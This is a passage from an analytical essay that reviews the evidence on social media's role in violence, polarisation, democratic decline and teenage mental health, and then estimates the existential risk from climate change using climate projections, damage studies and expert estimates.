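The British riots of 2024 provide clearer evidence of platforms recommending a falsehood to people who had not asked for it. After a teenager murdered three girls in Southport on 29 July, users on X and other platforms falsely claimed that he was a Muslim asylum seeker and gave him an invented name. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, found that X listed the false name among its trending topics and that TikTok suggested it to people searching for news of the attack. Over the following week, rioters attacked mosques and hotels housing asylum seekers.

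Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee concluded in July 2025 that platforms' business models encourage the spread of harmful content. It also thought that Britain's Online Safety Act would have made little difference even if it had been fully in force. But the committee could not determine from witness testimony how many rioters would have stayed at home if they had never seen the false name.

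### Outages in Germany and early users in Russia

In *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz studied more than 3,000 attacks on refugees in Germany between 2015 and early 2017. They measured how often people posted about refugees on the Facebook page of the far-right party Alternative for Germany, and how many people in each municipality used the page. In weeks with more of these posts, attacks rose most where Facebook use was highest.

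The link between posts and attacks could arise because bad news about refugees angers residents of certain towns, who then both post more and attack more. Müller and Schwarz therefore looked at internet and Facebook outages, which cut people off from posts but don't change the news, the refugees or the town's politics. The link largely disappeared during outages, as we would expect if the posts were causing some of the violence.

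The researchers told the *New York Times* in 2018 that the effect accounted for about a tenth of anti-refugee violence, or roughly 330 attacks. That is a substantial number of crimes, but the other nine-tenths had other causes. Outages remove private messages, event pages and chronological posts along with the ranked feed, so the study estimates the effect of social media as a whole rather than that of the algorithm.

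*Social Media and Xenophobia* (2019), by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, uses a different natural experiment to study hate crime in Russia. Pavel Durov founded VK, Russia's main social network, while he was at university in St Petersburg. Many of its first users were students there, who then brought in friends from their home towns. Some cities therefore gained more users because they had sent more students to the university in Durov's years. The researchers compared those students with slightly older and younger ones from the same cities, to check that they were not just measuring which cities send young people to St Petersburg.

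More VK users led to more ethnic hate crimes, but only in cities where nationalism was already strong before VK existed. The increase was larger for crimes committed by groups than by individuals, which suggests that VK helped people with similar views find each other. In a survey experiment, the researchers also found that VK had made some young and less educated people more xenophobic. These findings support the film's warning that social media can bring out the worst in people, but they also show how much the effect depends on existing attitudes.

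### Radio in Rwanda

Mass media incited atrocities long before social media platforms used recommender systems. In 1994, Hutu extremists in Rwanda killed at least half a million people, most of them from the Tutsi minority, in about 100 days. The radio station RTLM broadcast hatred of Tutsi and encouraged listeners to kill them, sometimes naming people and places. An international tribunal later convicted two of its founders.

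In *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014), the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott estimated the station's effect by comparing otherwise similar villages with better and worse RTLM reception. Reception depended partly on the hills between a village and the transmitter. He attributed about 10% of the violence, or some 51,000 perpetrators, to the station. The broadcasts increased militia violence more in neighbouring villages than in the villages that received them. This effect on neighbouring villages is a real example of the term *b* in the earlier equation, the effect of other people's exposure.

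Scott Straus, a political scientist who interviewed about 200 convicted perpetrators, is more sceptical. In a 2007 article on what others had called Rwanda's "radio machete", he argued that RTLM's limited coverage did not match where and when most of the killing began, and that most of the men he interviewed had joined because officials, neighbours or armed groups recruited them face to face. He accepted that the broadcasts had some effect, especially by emboldening hardliners and showing them who was in charge. The disagreement is therefore about the size of the station's effect, and even on the higher estimate, about 90% of the violence had other causes.

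The comparison weakens the idea that a medium needs engagement-based ranking to incite mass killing. RTLM broadcast the same programme to every listener and collected no clicks, yet it had a stronger documented effect on violence than any social media feed has. But RTLM needed a transmitter and staff, while the army in Myanmar could reach over a million people through pages that looked like fan sites. Social media makes incitement cheaper and easier to disguise, and can do so without favouring the worst posts.

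### From one country to the world

None of these outbreaks came close to ending civilisation. The Rwandan genocide killed a large part of the country's population, but Rwanda still has a functioning state. The British riots lasted about a week. Even in Myanmar, where the army seized power in 2021, the disaster has mostly affected the country and its neighbours.

Social media differs from a Rwandan radio station in that the same few companies operate in most countries, so one bad design decision could worsen many conflicts at once. But the Russian study suggests that it would not worsen them equally, because the effect depends on existing hatred. Myanmar and Rwanda also had organisers with weapons and state backing, which a social media feed can't supply by itself.

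Nuclear weapons remain the most likely way for violence in one country to lead to a global catastrophe. During a crisis between India and Pakistan, for example, a false report of a massacre might enrage the public and make it harder for either government to back down. This is plausible, but we can learn little about it from the evidence on hate crimes, because a mob can act on a rumour within hours, while the few people who can order a nuclear strike have intelligence services to check it. Social media could still affect their decisions by influencing the voters and rivals they fear, or it could help more reckless leaders into office.

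## Comparisons across countries and years: polarisation, democracy and mental health

Short experiments and studies of riots could both miss slow changes that affect a whole society. The film's evidence for such changes is that, in the years after social media spread, Americans came to dislike their political opponents more, many democracies weakened, and teenagers' mental health got worse. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt says in the film that the pattern among teenage girls "points to social media". Comparing countries is one way to test this inference. If social media is the main cause, similar trends should appear wherever people use it heavily.

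### What a correlation can hide

In a hypothetical town of 2,000 adults, a factory has closed and half the adults have lost their jobs. People without jobs have more time for Facebook, and they are also angrier. Half of them are hostile to the other political party, compared with a fifth of those still in work. Facebook has no effect on anyone's hostility there.

| | Heavy users | Hostile heavy users | Light users | Hostile light users |
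| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lost their jobs | 600 | 300 | 400 | 200 |
| Still in work | 200 | 40 | 800 | 160 |
| Whole town | 800 | 340 (42.5%) | 1,200 | 360 (30%) |

A researcher who surveyed the town would find more hostility among heavy users and might well blame Facebook. This mistake is called confounding. A third factor, the factory closure, has raised both Facebook use and hostility. The difference disappears when the researcher compares heavy and light users within each row, but that is possible only if the survey asked about jobs.

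Reverse causation would also produce the same pattern. If people who are already furious about the closure join Facebook groups to argue about it, their anger is increasing their Facebook use. Surveys that follow the same people for years can help establish which came first. Natural experiments, such as the one on VK's early users in Russia, provide better evidence, but most research on national trends has nothing comparable.

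### Polarisation in twelve democracies

Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, in *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, combined 149 surveys from 12 rich democracies, the oldest from the 1960s. In the United States, the gap between people's ratings of their own party and of other parties grew from 27.4 points out of 100 in 1978 to 56.3 in 2020. The table gives each country's average change in this gap, in points per decade.

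| Country | Whole period | Since 2000 | Surveys since 2000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | +5.6 | +9.3 | 5 |
| Switzerland | +5.1 | +0.4 | 3 |
| France | +2.6 | +5.1 | 4 |
| Denmark | +2.1 | +3.4 | 5 |
| Canada | +1.5 | +4.7 | 5 |
| New Zealand | +1.4 | +3.4 | 6 |
| Japan | −0.3 | +6.6 | 3 |
| Australia | −0.5 | +0.5 | 7 |
| Britain | −1.1 | −0.1 | 5 |
| Norway | −1.5 | +0.4 | 5 |
| Sweden | −3.0 | +3.4 | 3 |
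| Germany | −3.7 | −2.4 | 18 |

Over the whole period, polarisation rose in six countries and fell in six. Internet use spread in all of them, but neither its spread nor the share of people getting news online matched the differences in polarisation between countries. Germans became less hostile to other parties in the years they joined Facebook. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that social media increases polarisation wherever people adopt it.

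The figures since 2000 fit the film's argument better. The trend is upward in ten of the 12 countries, and in the United States it is more than three times as steep as before. But most countries have only a few surveys from these years, and only the American rise and the German fall are statistically significant. The year 2000 is also an awkward place to split the data, since Facebook didn't exist until 2004.

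Social media could still have slowed the fall in polarisation in Germany. Many things affect a country's trend, so the comparison can show that social media was not the dominant influence everywhere, but not that it had no influence. Social media might also do more damage in some political systems than others, especially in two-party countries with partisan cable news.

In 2017, the same economists had found that polarisation within the United States grew fastest among older people, who were the least likely to use the internet or social media. Older people could have picked up some of the hostility from others, but in the film's account people are polarised by their own feeds, so the heaviest users should have changed most.

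### Nearly 500 studies of digital media and democracy

Social media might also harm democracy in ways other than polarisation. Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues (2022), in *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media*, collected 496 articles published before mid-September 2021. They found 354 associations between digital media use and the ten most-studied outcomes, and sorted each association by whether it was good or bad for democracy.

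People who used digital media more tended to take part in politics more. They also tended to know more about politics and see more varied news, though the findings on these two points were less consistent. But digital media use was also generally associated with lower trust in institutions and with more hatred, polarisation, populism and exposure to misinformation. Only 24 articles used methods that can support claims about cause and effect, and their results mostly matched these patterns.

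Most of the benefits appeared in emerging democracies in South America, Africa and South Asia, and most of the harm in Europe and the United States. Some effects are hard to classify as good or bad. In authoritarian countries in Asia, unrestricted internet access reduced people's trust in the political system. That would be worrying in a democracy such as Sweden, but may be a step towards freedom in a dictatorship. In Malaysia, internet access reduced support for an authoritarian government.

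This is the broadest evidence that the film's concerns about democracy are justified, but it shows little about how serious the damage is. The studies were too varied for the researchers to calculate an average effect, so they counted how many found effects in each direction, which means a tiny increase in polarisation counts the same as a huge one. "Digital media" covers everything from having an internet connection to seeing particular posts, and few of the studies isolate the effect of a ranking algorithm. There were also too many articles to check each one for confounding, so something else could explain some of the correlations, as in the factory town.

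Xia, Ye and Debnath later repeated the review in *A Comment on "A Systematic Review of Worldwide Causal and Correlational Evidence"*, adding 110 articles published up to March 2024, and confirmed its main findings. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development announced this in a press release, *The evidence is piling up*, and wrote in the headline that digital media "threatens democracy". Lisa Oswald, who co-led the original review, is more careful in the text, where she describes the accumulating evidence as correlational and says researchers still urgently need to find out "What causes what?"

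### The decline of democracy since 2000

The most detailed figures on democracy come from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg that asks more than 4,200 scholars and other experts to rate countries. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. About 74% of people lived in autocracies, up from 50% in 2005. Democracy was deteriorating in 44 countries and improving in 18. The United States lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years, and V-Dem now classes it as an electoral democracy, where elections are free but checks on government are weaker.

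The timing of democracy's decline fits the film's argument better or worse depending on how countries are averaged. If every country counts equally, democracy peaked in 2012 and has since fallen by 10%, so the decline began as smartphones and social media were becoming widespread. Weighted by population, it peaked in 2003, the year before Facebook was founded, and has since fallen by 30%. Weighted by the size of economies, it peaked in 2000. Social media can't have started a decline that began before it existed, but it could have sped one up, and the number of countries moving towards autocracy did grow faster in the 2010s.

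V-Dem's experts rate what governments do, such as jailing opponents or rigging elections, so their ratings don't measure how much platforms contributed. The most widespread change of the past decade is in government censorship of the media, which worsened in 44 countries. Social media may have helped a president who censors newspapers win office, but showing that would require evidence about voters. Autocrats also seem to regard social media as a threat. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues note that by spring 2022 Russia had banned most platforms that could bypass its state-controlled media.

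Whether a dystopia would be permanent depends on whether countries can recover. Brazil and Poland, where many people use social media, have both recently reversed a slide towards autocracy. Nord and colleagues report that about 70% of autocracies that begin to democratise become democracies. But few are beginning to, and in Russia and Türkiye the slide stopped only because a stable autocracy had taken hold. They also judge the current wave of autocratisation to be worse than that of the 1930s in length, scope and magnitude, though the earlier wave shows that democracies can collapse in large numbers without social media.

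### Teenage girls and the smartphone

In the film, Haidt says that hospital admissions for self-harm among American girls had risen since about 2010, by 62% among older teenagers and 189% among those aged roughly 10 to 14. Suicide had risen 70% and 151% in the same two groups, compared with the first decade of the century. He notes that the younger girls started from a very low rate. If one girl in 100,000 had died by suicide each year before, a 151% rise would bring the rate to about 2.5 in 100,000.

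He made the case most recently in Haidt and Rausch (2026), *Social media is harming adolescents at a scale large enough*, a chapter in this year's World Happiness Report. The chapter separates the question of whether social media is safe for teenagers today from the question of whether it caused the rise in mental illness in the early 2010s. The evidence that it is unsafe is strong for what Haidt and Rausch call direct harms. In an internal Instagram survey, 13% of users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week. Haidt and Rausch also think social media caused much of the earlier rise in mental illness, but they concede that today's surveys and experiments alone cannot settle this.

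The dispute is mainly about depression and anxiety. In Epstein's *The Anxious Generation*, an interview about Haidt's book of the same name, Haidt says that he and his critics agree on a correlation of about 0.15 between hours on social media and these symptoms. Differences in use are therefore associated with about 2% of the variation in symptoms (0.15 squared). A correlation this small can still matter. *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* followed 1,195 Australian students and estimated that about six more in every 100 teenagers would have serious depressive symptoms a year later if they used social media for more than two hours a day rather than less than one (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 9.9). Measuring use first makes reverse causation less likely, but the study was not an experiment.

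Critics reply that the trend looks different elsewhere. In *World Happiness Report 2026*, Helliwell, Layard and colleagues (2026) report that outside North America and Western Europe, young people's happiness has not fallen relative to adults', although social media is just as common there. According to the Wellbeing Research Centre at Oxford, which publishes the report, people under 25 are happier than they were about 20 years ago in 85 of 136 countries. In the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, this group's average life rating has dropped by 0.86 points out of 10. Haidt and Rausch counter with surveys of 15-year-olds, whose life satisfaction fell in 40 of 47 countries and territories between 2015 and 2018. Both sets of figures can be right because they cover different ages and years.

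Recent reviews have not settled the argument. Lien and Feng (2026), in *Social Media Use and Mental Health in Adolescents and Young Adults*, pooled 59 studies of 547,697 people and found no significant difference by region or gender in how social media use related to well-being and distress. If the link is much the same everywhere, something else must help explain why young people in English-speaking countries have fared so badly. Agyapong-Opoku, Agyapong-Opoku and colleagues (2026), in *An Overview of the Effects of Social Media Use on Youth*, describe the findings of earlier reviews as inconsistent, with benefits as well as harms. This is partly because measurement is crude. A study that counts only hours of use treats messaging a friend the same as reading posts about self-harm. When Sursely, Baran and colleagues (2025), in *Time Out*, searched for studies that measured more than hours,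 they had to discard 133 of 217.

Even if Haidt is entirely right that social media caused the whole rise in teenage depression, self-harm and suicide, that would be a public-health disaster and a good reason to keep children off the platforms, but not a threat to humanity's survival. Smoking kills more than seven million people a year, far more than anyone attributes to social media, and nobody calls it an existential risk, because societies carry on and can reduce the harm when they choose to. Countries can also reduce the harm from social media, as Australia tried to do in December 2025 by barring under-16s from major platforms. A more anxious generation might conceivably be worse at handling a pandemic or a war, but no one has shown this, and it would make social media a risk factor at most.

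### Whether the anger comes from somewhere else

The main rival explanation is that economic and political problems make people angry, and they express that anger on social media. Jacobin's reviewer asks whether young people's lives have simply got worse, and how anyone could prove that platforms do more than magnify existing trends. He also doubts that polarisation is always bad, since it may show that people are engaging with politics again. The finding that digital media use is associated with more political participation partly supports this view.

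The film and Jacobin, its socialist critic, agree more than they seem to. Scientific American's *Big Tech, Out-of-Control Capitalism and the End of Civilization* observes that the film eventually names capitalism as the root of the problem, when Rosenstein condemns a "religion of profit at all costs". In the film, the pursuit of profit produces harmful feeds, which make people angry. Jacobin argues that capitalism does much of the damage directly. Better feeds should therefore calm people down a lot if the film is right and hardly at all if Jacobin is. When researchers improved feeds, hostility fell slightly, which is closer to Jacobin's prediction, although the trials changed the feeds of only a few people for a few months.

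But the international comparison gives little support to the economic explanation either. Boxell and colleagues found that polarisation had not risen more in countries where inequality or trade had grown faster. Polarisation among politicians was the factor that fitted best. In the United States, part of that began long before the internet, when the parties realigned in the South after the civil rights era. But politicians also respond to angry voters, so the influence could run in both directions, and with only 12 countries some factors could correlate with polarisation by chance. In their 2020 draft, which covered nine countries, Boxell and colleagues favoured causes more particular to the United States, such as racial divisions and partisan cable news. They were more cautious in the published version, which covered 12.

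The two explanations can also both be true. In Russia, the social network VK increased hate crime only in cities where nationalism was already strong, so the additional crimes depended on both. When causes combine like this, no single percentage of the harm can be attributed to social media, because removing either cause would prevent the same crimes.

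## Climate models and damage estimates: how likely an existential catastrophe is

Researchers still dispute how much of the harm in the film comes from social media feeds, but they established long ago that greenhouse gases from human activity are warming the planet. As Ord explains in *The Precipice Revisited*, a 2024 update to his book, they still have to estimate how much carbon people will emit, how much warming that carbon will cause, and how much damage the warming will do. Each estimate is less certain than the one before, and the probability of an existential catastrophe depends heavily on the damage estimate.

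### How hot current policies would make the world

Humans have warmed the planet by nearly 1.4°C since pre-industrial times, and Health Policy Watch's *World has missed 1.5C warming target, UN declares* gives the current rate as about a quarter of a degree per decade. The UN Environment Programme's Emissions Gap Report of October 2026 projected warming of 2.8°C by 2100 if governments keep their present policies. If countries deliver their latest pledges in full, the figure is 2.6°C, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). Rogelj (2026), who co-wrote the report, gives 2.1°C for the most optimistic case, in which countries also meet their long-term net-zero targets.

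The outlook for the pledges has worsened. IIASA's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections* (2025) gives 2.3 to 2.5°C from the previous year's report, and Rogelj attributes the deterioration mainly to policy reversals in the United States. According to UNEP's summary, reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), warming will now pass 1.5°C whatever governments do. With drastic cuts, it could still peak at 1.7 to 1.8°C and return to 1.5°C by 2100, but that would also require removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, and UNEP is not sure this is possible.

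Warming has roughly a two-in-three chance of staying below UNEP's headline figures, so they are slightly higher than its central estimates. *An assessment of current policy scenarios over the 21st century*, Hausfather's review of published projections, found a median of 2.7°C under current policies, with a range of 1.9 to 3.7°C after adding uncertainties about emissions and the climate's response. Many of the scientists who write for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, are more pessimistic. In a survey Hausfather cites, 58% of the IPCC scientists polled saw at least an even chance of reaching 3°C by 2100.

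Fifteen years ago, many researchers expected 4 or 5°C of warming. The scenarios that climate modellers use now reflect lower expectations. In April 2026, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues published a new set in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. They dropped the old worst case, RCP8.5, which they now consider implausible. The highest scenario now leads to 3.3°C by 2100 instead of 4.6°C, according to bne IntelliNews' *Climate modellers cut the worst case for the first time* (2026).

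ScienceAlert's *Scientists rule out a worst-case climate scenario* explains that RCP8.5 was always a worst case, chosen from around the 90th percentile of the scenarios available in 2011. President Trump nonetheless announced that the UN had admitted its projections were wrong. Andrew King, one of the researchers who retired RCP8.5, credits efforts to tackle climate change for the improved outlook. Hausfather thinks we largely can't know how much of the improvement came from policy and cheap clean energy, and how much from the old scenarios having been unrealistic.

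### How much hotter it could get

Emissions are only part of the uncertainty. The rest comes mostly from climate sensitivity, which is how much the planet would eventually warm if the concentration of carbon dioxide doubled. Each doubling adds about the same amount:

eventual warming = climate sensitivity × number of doublings

By itself, a doubling would cause about 1.2°C of warming. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and clouds change too. If feedbacks like these account for a fraction f of the total warming, then:

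climate sensitivity = 1.2 / (1 − f)

If the feedback factor f is 0.6, climate sensitivity is 3.0°C. It falls to 2.4°C if f is 0.5 and rises to 4.0°C if f is 0.7. Underestimating f therefore causes a larger error in sensitivity than overestimating it by the same amount, which helps explain why scientists have found extreme warming so hard to rule out.

When Ord wrote his book, the IPCC's range for climate sensitivity was 1.5 to 4.5°C, and the IPCC gave only a two-thirds chance that the true value was inside it. That left about a 1 in 6 chance that it was higher. In 2021 the IPCC narrowed the range to 2.5 to 4°C and judged it 95% likely that sensitivity is below 5°C.

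Some later research points to lower climate sensitivity and some to higher. Cooper et al. (2026), in *Paleoclimate pattern effects help constrain climate sensitivity and 21st-century warming*, used evidence from the last ice age and from a warm period about three million years ago to estimate a sensitivity of 2.8°C, with a 90% range of 2.1 to 4.0°C. Wilson Kemsley, Nowack and Ceppi (2026) studied clouds and concluded, as their title puts it, that recent analyses "indicate higher climate sensitivity". Satellite measurements also suggest that the mildest outcomes are less likely. Frontiers Planet Prize's *Constraints on low climate sensitivity models* reports that models with a sensitivity below 2.5°C fail to reproduce the measured trend in how much heat the Earth takes in and gives off.

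As a rough calculation, suppose that current policies lead to 2.7°C of warming by 2100 if climate sensitivity is 3°C, and that warming is proportional to sensitivity. At a sensitivity of 5°C, the same emissions would bring 4.5°C. The real figure for 2100 would be lower, because the oceans take centuries to warm fully. Reaching 6°C by 2100 would require a sensitivity of about 6.7°C, far outside the IPCC's range.

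Warming of 4°C this century is unlikely but possible, and 6°C is very unlikely unless emissions rise well above their current path. But forests, soils and oceans could absorb less carbon than expected, which would leave more of it in the air. Continued emissions would also add to the warming after 2100, as Hausfather points out.

### Deaths and lost income

Even the likely amount of warming will kill many people. The World Health Organization has estimated about 250,000 additional deaths a year between 2030 and 2050 from malnutrition, malaria, diarrhoea and heat stress. In *The Mortality Cost of Carbon*, R. Daniel Bressler (2021) estimated 83 million additional deaths by 2100. He assumed 4.1°C of warming, considerably more than current policies imply, but counted only deaths caused directly by temperature. Deaths from floods, famine, infectious disease and war would add to that total.

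Some published figures are far higher. In January 2025 Britain's Institute and Faculty of Actuaries and the University of Exeter warned in *Planetary Solvency* that 3°C of warming by 2050 could lead to more than four billion deaths. At the present pace of a quarter of a degree per decade, warming would reach about 2°C by then. Reaching 3°C would require the pace to rise immediately to more than two and a half times that. The report's death figure marks a level of severity on a risk scale and does not come from a model of who would die and how.

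Estimates of economic loss also vary enormously. The economist William Nordhaus, who won a Nobel prize for his work on climate change, used a simple formula in the 2016 version of his model:

loss of world income = 0.236% × (warming in °C)²

This gives a loss of 1.9% at 2.8°C and 8.5% at 6°C. Marshall Burke, Solomon Hsiang and Edward Miguel (2015), in *Global Non-linear Effect of Temperature on Economic Production*, studied how countries' economic growth had responded to hotter and cooler years. They projected that incomes in 2100 would be 23% lower under RCP8.5 than without climate change. People would not necessarily be poorer than today. If average income grew by 2% a year until 2100, it would be 4.3 times as high as now without climate change, and 3.3 times as high with the 23% loss.

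The method is sensitive to faulty data. A 2024 paper in *Nature* by Maximilian Kotz and colleagues projected a 19% loss by mid-century, and central banks used it in their scenarios. Critics then found that faulty data from one country, Uzbekistan, had inflated the results, and Kotz and colleagues retracted the paper in December 2025.

A 2025 report for the US Energy Department argued instead that warming might do less economic damage than people commonly believe and that aggressive policies could do more harm than good. *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (2026) notes that a rival report from the US National Academies did not discuss what such policies would cost. The dispute is over how much to spend on cutting emissions, and both sides could be wrong about that without humanity's survival being at stake.

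These economic estimates are of little use for judging existential risk. Nordhaus's formula would not reduce world income to zero until warming passed 20°C, so it excludes collapse by assumption. Burke and colleagues extrapolate from ordinary hot years in functioning countries, so their model cannot show a state collapsing.

### Could the planet become uninhabitable?

The most direct way warming could end humanity is a runaway greenhouse effect, in which water vapor from evaporating oceans traps so much heat that the planet ends up like Venus. Ord wanted to tell readers of his book that they could ignore this risk. In *#72* (2020), a podcast episode by Robert Wiblin, Arden Koehler and Keiran Harris, he explained that he mostly could, because a paper in *Nature* had found that no amount of carbon dioxide would trigger the effect without a brighter sun. But some models suggest that a "moist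 greenhouse" might be possible, with around 40°C of extra warming. Ord does not expect either to happen. He was frustrated that scientists treated the moist greenhouse as a separate matter, since its effects on people would be nearly the same.

The distant past does less to settle the question than he had hoped. The Earth has been much hotter before without losing its oceans, but the continents were arranged differently then, and the measurements are often thousands of years apart, so they could miss short spikes in temperature. Today's warming may also be faster than anything in the record.

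Burning every known reserve of fossil fuel, about 5,000 billion tonnes of carbon, would cause an estimated 9 to 13°C of warming. People now emit about 11 billion tonnes of carbon a year as carbon dioxide, so burning it all would take more than four centuries at the present rate. Frozen methane under the seabed holds a similar amount of carbon, and permafrost also holds a lot. Scientists expect any large release to take centuries, but Ord could find no firm upper limit on such a release.

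Parts of the world could become too hot to live in at far less warming than it would take to boil the oceans. People cool themselves by sweating, which stops working when the air is both very hot and very humid. In *An Adaptability Limit to Climate Change Due to Heat Stress* (2010), Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber calculated that at about 7°C of global warming, nobody could survive outdoors for more than a few hours in some places. At 11 or 12°C, those places would include most of the areas where people now live. Later laboratory tests found that even healthy young adults reach their limit sooner than Sherwood and Huber had assumed, so deadly heat will arrive at lower levels of warming.

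Ord looked at models of up to 20°C of warming and concluded that coasts and high plateaus such as Tibet would still be habitable. He said that if astronomers found a planet with a third of the Earth's land, nobody would conclude that it could never support a civilisation. Wiblin objected that a much smaller population might be unable to sustain specialised industries, such as making microchips, and could stop advancing. Ord agreed that this must be true below some population size, since ten people could not do it. But the world of 1800 had about a billion people and later industrialised, and a billion survivors would start with much more knowledge.

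This is a good argument about where people could live after the warming, but it leaves out how they would get there. Billions of people would have to move, mostly across borders, into countries that might try to keep them out. Even if the remaining habitable land could support a civilisation, there could be a terrible war over who gets to live there.

### Harvests and tipping points

Warming can cause crops to fail well before the heat becomes too much for people to survive. Andrew Hultgren and colleagues (2025), in *Impacts of Climate Change on Global Agriculture Accounting for Adaptation*, estimated that each degree of warming reduces the world's food production by about 120 calories per person per day, or 4.4% of recommended intake, even after farmers adapt. Going from today's 1.4°C to 2.8°C would reduce it by about 170 calories per person per day. The world could make up for that by diverting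 crops from livestock, which receive more than a third of crop calories, but poor people could still starve if prices rose sharply.

Several bad harvests at once would be more dangerous than a gradual decline. *Future Warming Increases Probability of Globally Synchronized Maize Production Shocks* (Tigchelaar et al., 2018) estimates the chance that the four largest maize exporters all lose more than 10% of their crop in the same year. That chance is almost zero today, but it rises to 7% a year at 2°C of warming and 86% at 4°C, assuming farmers grow the same varieties in the same places. A shock like that could cause famines and topple governments, but it would not by itself stop people from farming the following year.

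Tipping points are thresholds beyond which part of the climate system keeps changing even if warming stops. The *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*, by 160 researchers led from the University of Exeter, concluded that the world had reached the first major one, that of warm-water coral reefs. Their threshold is probably around 1.2°C of warming, which the planet has already passed. The report also warned that the Amazon rainforest and the Atlantic overturning circulation, the currents that carry warm water north, could be at risk below 2°C.

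A collapse of the Atlantic circulation would be a global disaster. According to the 2023 edition of the report, a collapse combined with global warming could make about half the world's wheat and maize land unsuitable for those crops. Scientists disagree about how likely this is. Jonathan Baker and colleagues (2025) found that the circulation weakened but continued in all 34 climate models they examined, even under extreme conditions. Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues (2025) ran a smaller set of models past 2100 and saw a shutdown in 70% of the high-emission runs and 37% of the intermediate-emission runs.

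People also worry that tipping points could set each other off and make the planet much hotter. Thawing permafrost, the best-measured feedback, is too weak to do this soon. The IPCC estimates that it will release about 18 billion tonnes of carbon as carbon dioxide by 2100 for each degree of warming. At 2.8°C, that is about 50 billion tonnes of carbon, or 185 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. UNEP estimates that 200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide adds around 0.1°C, so permafrost would raise total warming from 2.8°C to about 2.9°C.

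Clouds could have a much larger effect. In a simulation by Tapio Schneider and colleagues (2019), the low clouds that shade subtropical oceans broke up when carbon dioxide passed 1,200 parts per million, adding about 8°C of warming. But current policies would bring the concentration to roughly half that by 2100, and the simulation covered only a small patch of sky in detail.

### "Climate Endgame" and its critics

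*Climate Endgame* (2022), by the existential risk researcher Luke Kemp and ten colleagues, argues that these dangers should be studied together, even though each looks survivable alone. A heatwave could coincide with a failed harvest, an export ban, a financial crisis and a border war, each making the others harder to handle. Most damage estimates add up separate losses and leave out such cascades. The paper also points out that climate change played a part in every mass extinction in Earth's history and has contributed to the fall of past societies.

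Kemp and colleagues do not quantify the risk, but they call for research into it, including how many people could die and which societies are most fragile. They suggest the term "global decimation" for the loss of at least a tenth of the world's population and severe disruption of vital systems such as food. A tenth is more than 800 million people, about ten times Bressler's estimate of deaths from heat.

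Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr and Justin Ritchie soon disputed Kemp and colleagues' claim that scientists neglect the worst cases. In *Catastrophic Climate Risks Should Be Neither Understated nor Overstated* (2022), they argued that researchers had studied extreme scenarios too much. Thousands of papers had used the high-emissions scenario RCP8.5, often as though it were the expected future. Kemp and colleagues replied that catastrophic risks are still neglected, and that studying them need not cause despair.

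Both sides have a point, because they are counting different kinds of study. Many studies have estimated what 4 or 5°C of warming would do to rainfall or maize yields, but very few have followed the consequences through to famine, migration and war. The retirement of RCP8.5 strengthens the critics' case about emissions but leaves Kemp's argument about cascades largely intact, since a fragile society might collapse with less than 4°C of warming. IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7*, from a consortium of modelling groups, adds that warming could exceed 4°C by 2100 even under the new, lower top scenario if the climate proves more sensitive than expected.

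There is little good evidence on the social side of these cascades. When Katharine Mach and colleagues (2019) asked 11 experts how much climate had affected armed conflict within countries over the past century, their estimates ranged from 3% to 20% of the risk. The experts thought that poverty, weak governments and past violence mattered more. They gave a 26% chance that 4°C of warming would substantially increase the risk of conflict, twice the chance they gave for 2°C. Neither level of warming has happened yet, so these two forecasts rest on the experts' informed judgment.

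### One in 1,000 or one in 100,000

Ord's best guess in 2020 was that climate change had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe over the next century. Most of that estimate allows for something nobody has thought of, rather than the routes above. When discussing human extinction or a permanent collapse, he told Wiblin and colleagues, "I just don't know of any effect that could plausibly cause that."

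He compares this with nuclear weapons. People feared from 1945 that the weapons could end the world, but until the early 1980s scientists had not identified nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests. Planetary scientists found it partly by studying dust storms on Mars, and might easily have missed it. Changing the climate at an unprecedented rate could have an equally unexpected effect.

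In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord judged that the risk had fallen. Emissions were heading between the lowest two of the four pathways scientists had used, and a narrower range for climate sensitivity made extreme warming seem less likely. He added that cutting emissions had made the world safer, while the sensitivity research showed that it had already been safer than people feared.

In his book-length 2022 report, *Climate Change & Longtermism*, John Halstead tried several ways of modelling the direct risk of extinction and struggled to get it above 1 in 100,000. 80,000 Hours, the careers charity that produces Wiblin's podcast, also puts the direct risk lower than Ord does. Like Ord, they think climate change could do more harm by making other threats worse.

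A simple calculation shows where they differ:

existential risk = chance of extreme warming × chance that it causes permanent collapse

Suppose the chance of extreme warming is 5%. The chance that it leads to permanent collapse would then have to be 2% to get Ord's 1 in 1,000, or 0.02% to get Halstead's 1 in 100,000. The comparison is rough, because Halstead's figure covers only extinction and Ord's includes the risk from less extreme warming. More research could show whether the 5% should be 3% or 8%, but no experiment or historical record can show whether the chance of collapse is 2% or 0.02%, because no industrial civilisation has ever experienced 4°C of warming.

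*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) found something similar for ordinary policy choices. Its simulations tested 100 emissions policies in 100 possible versions of the world. How much people would regret choosing the wrong policy depended most on the assumptions about society and damage.

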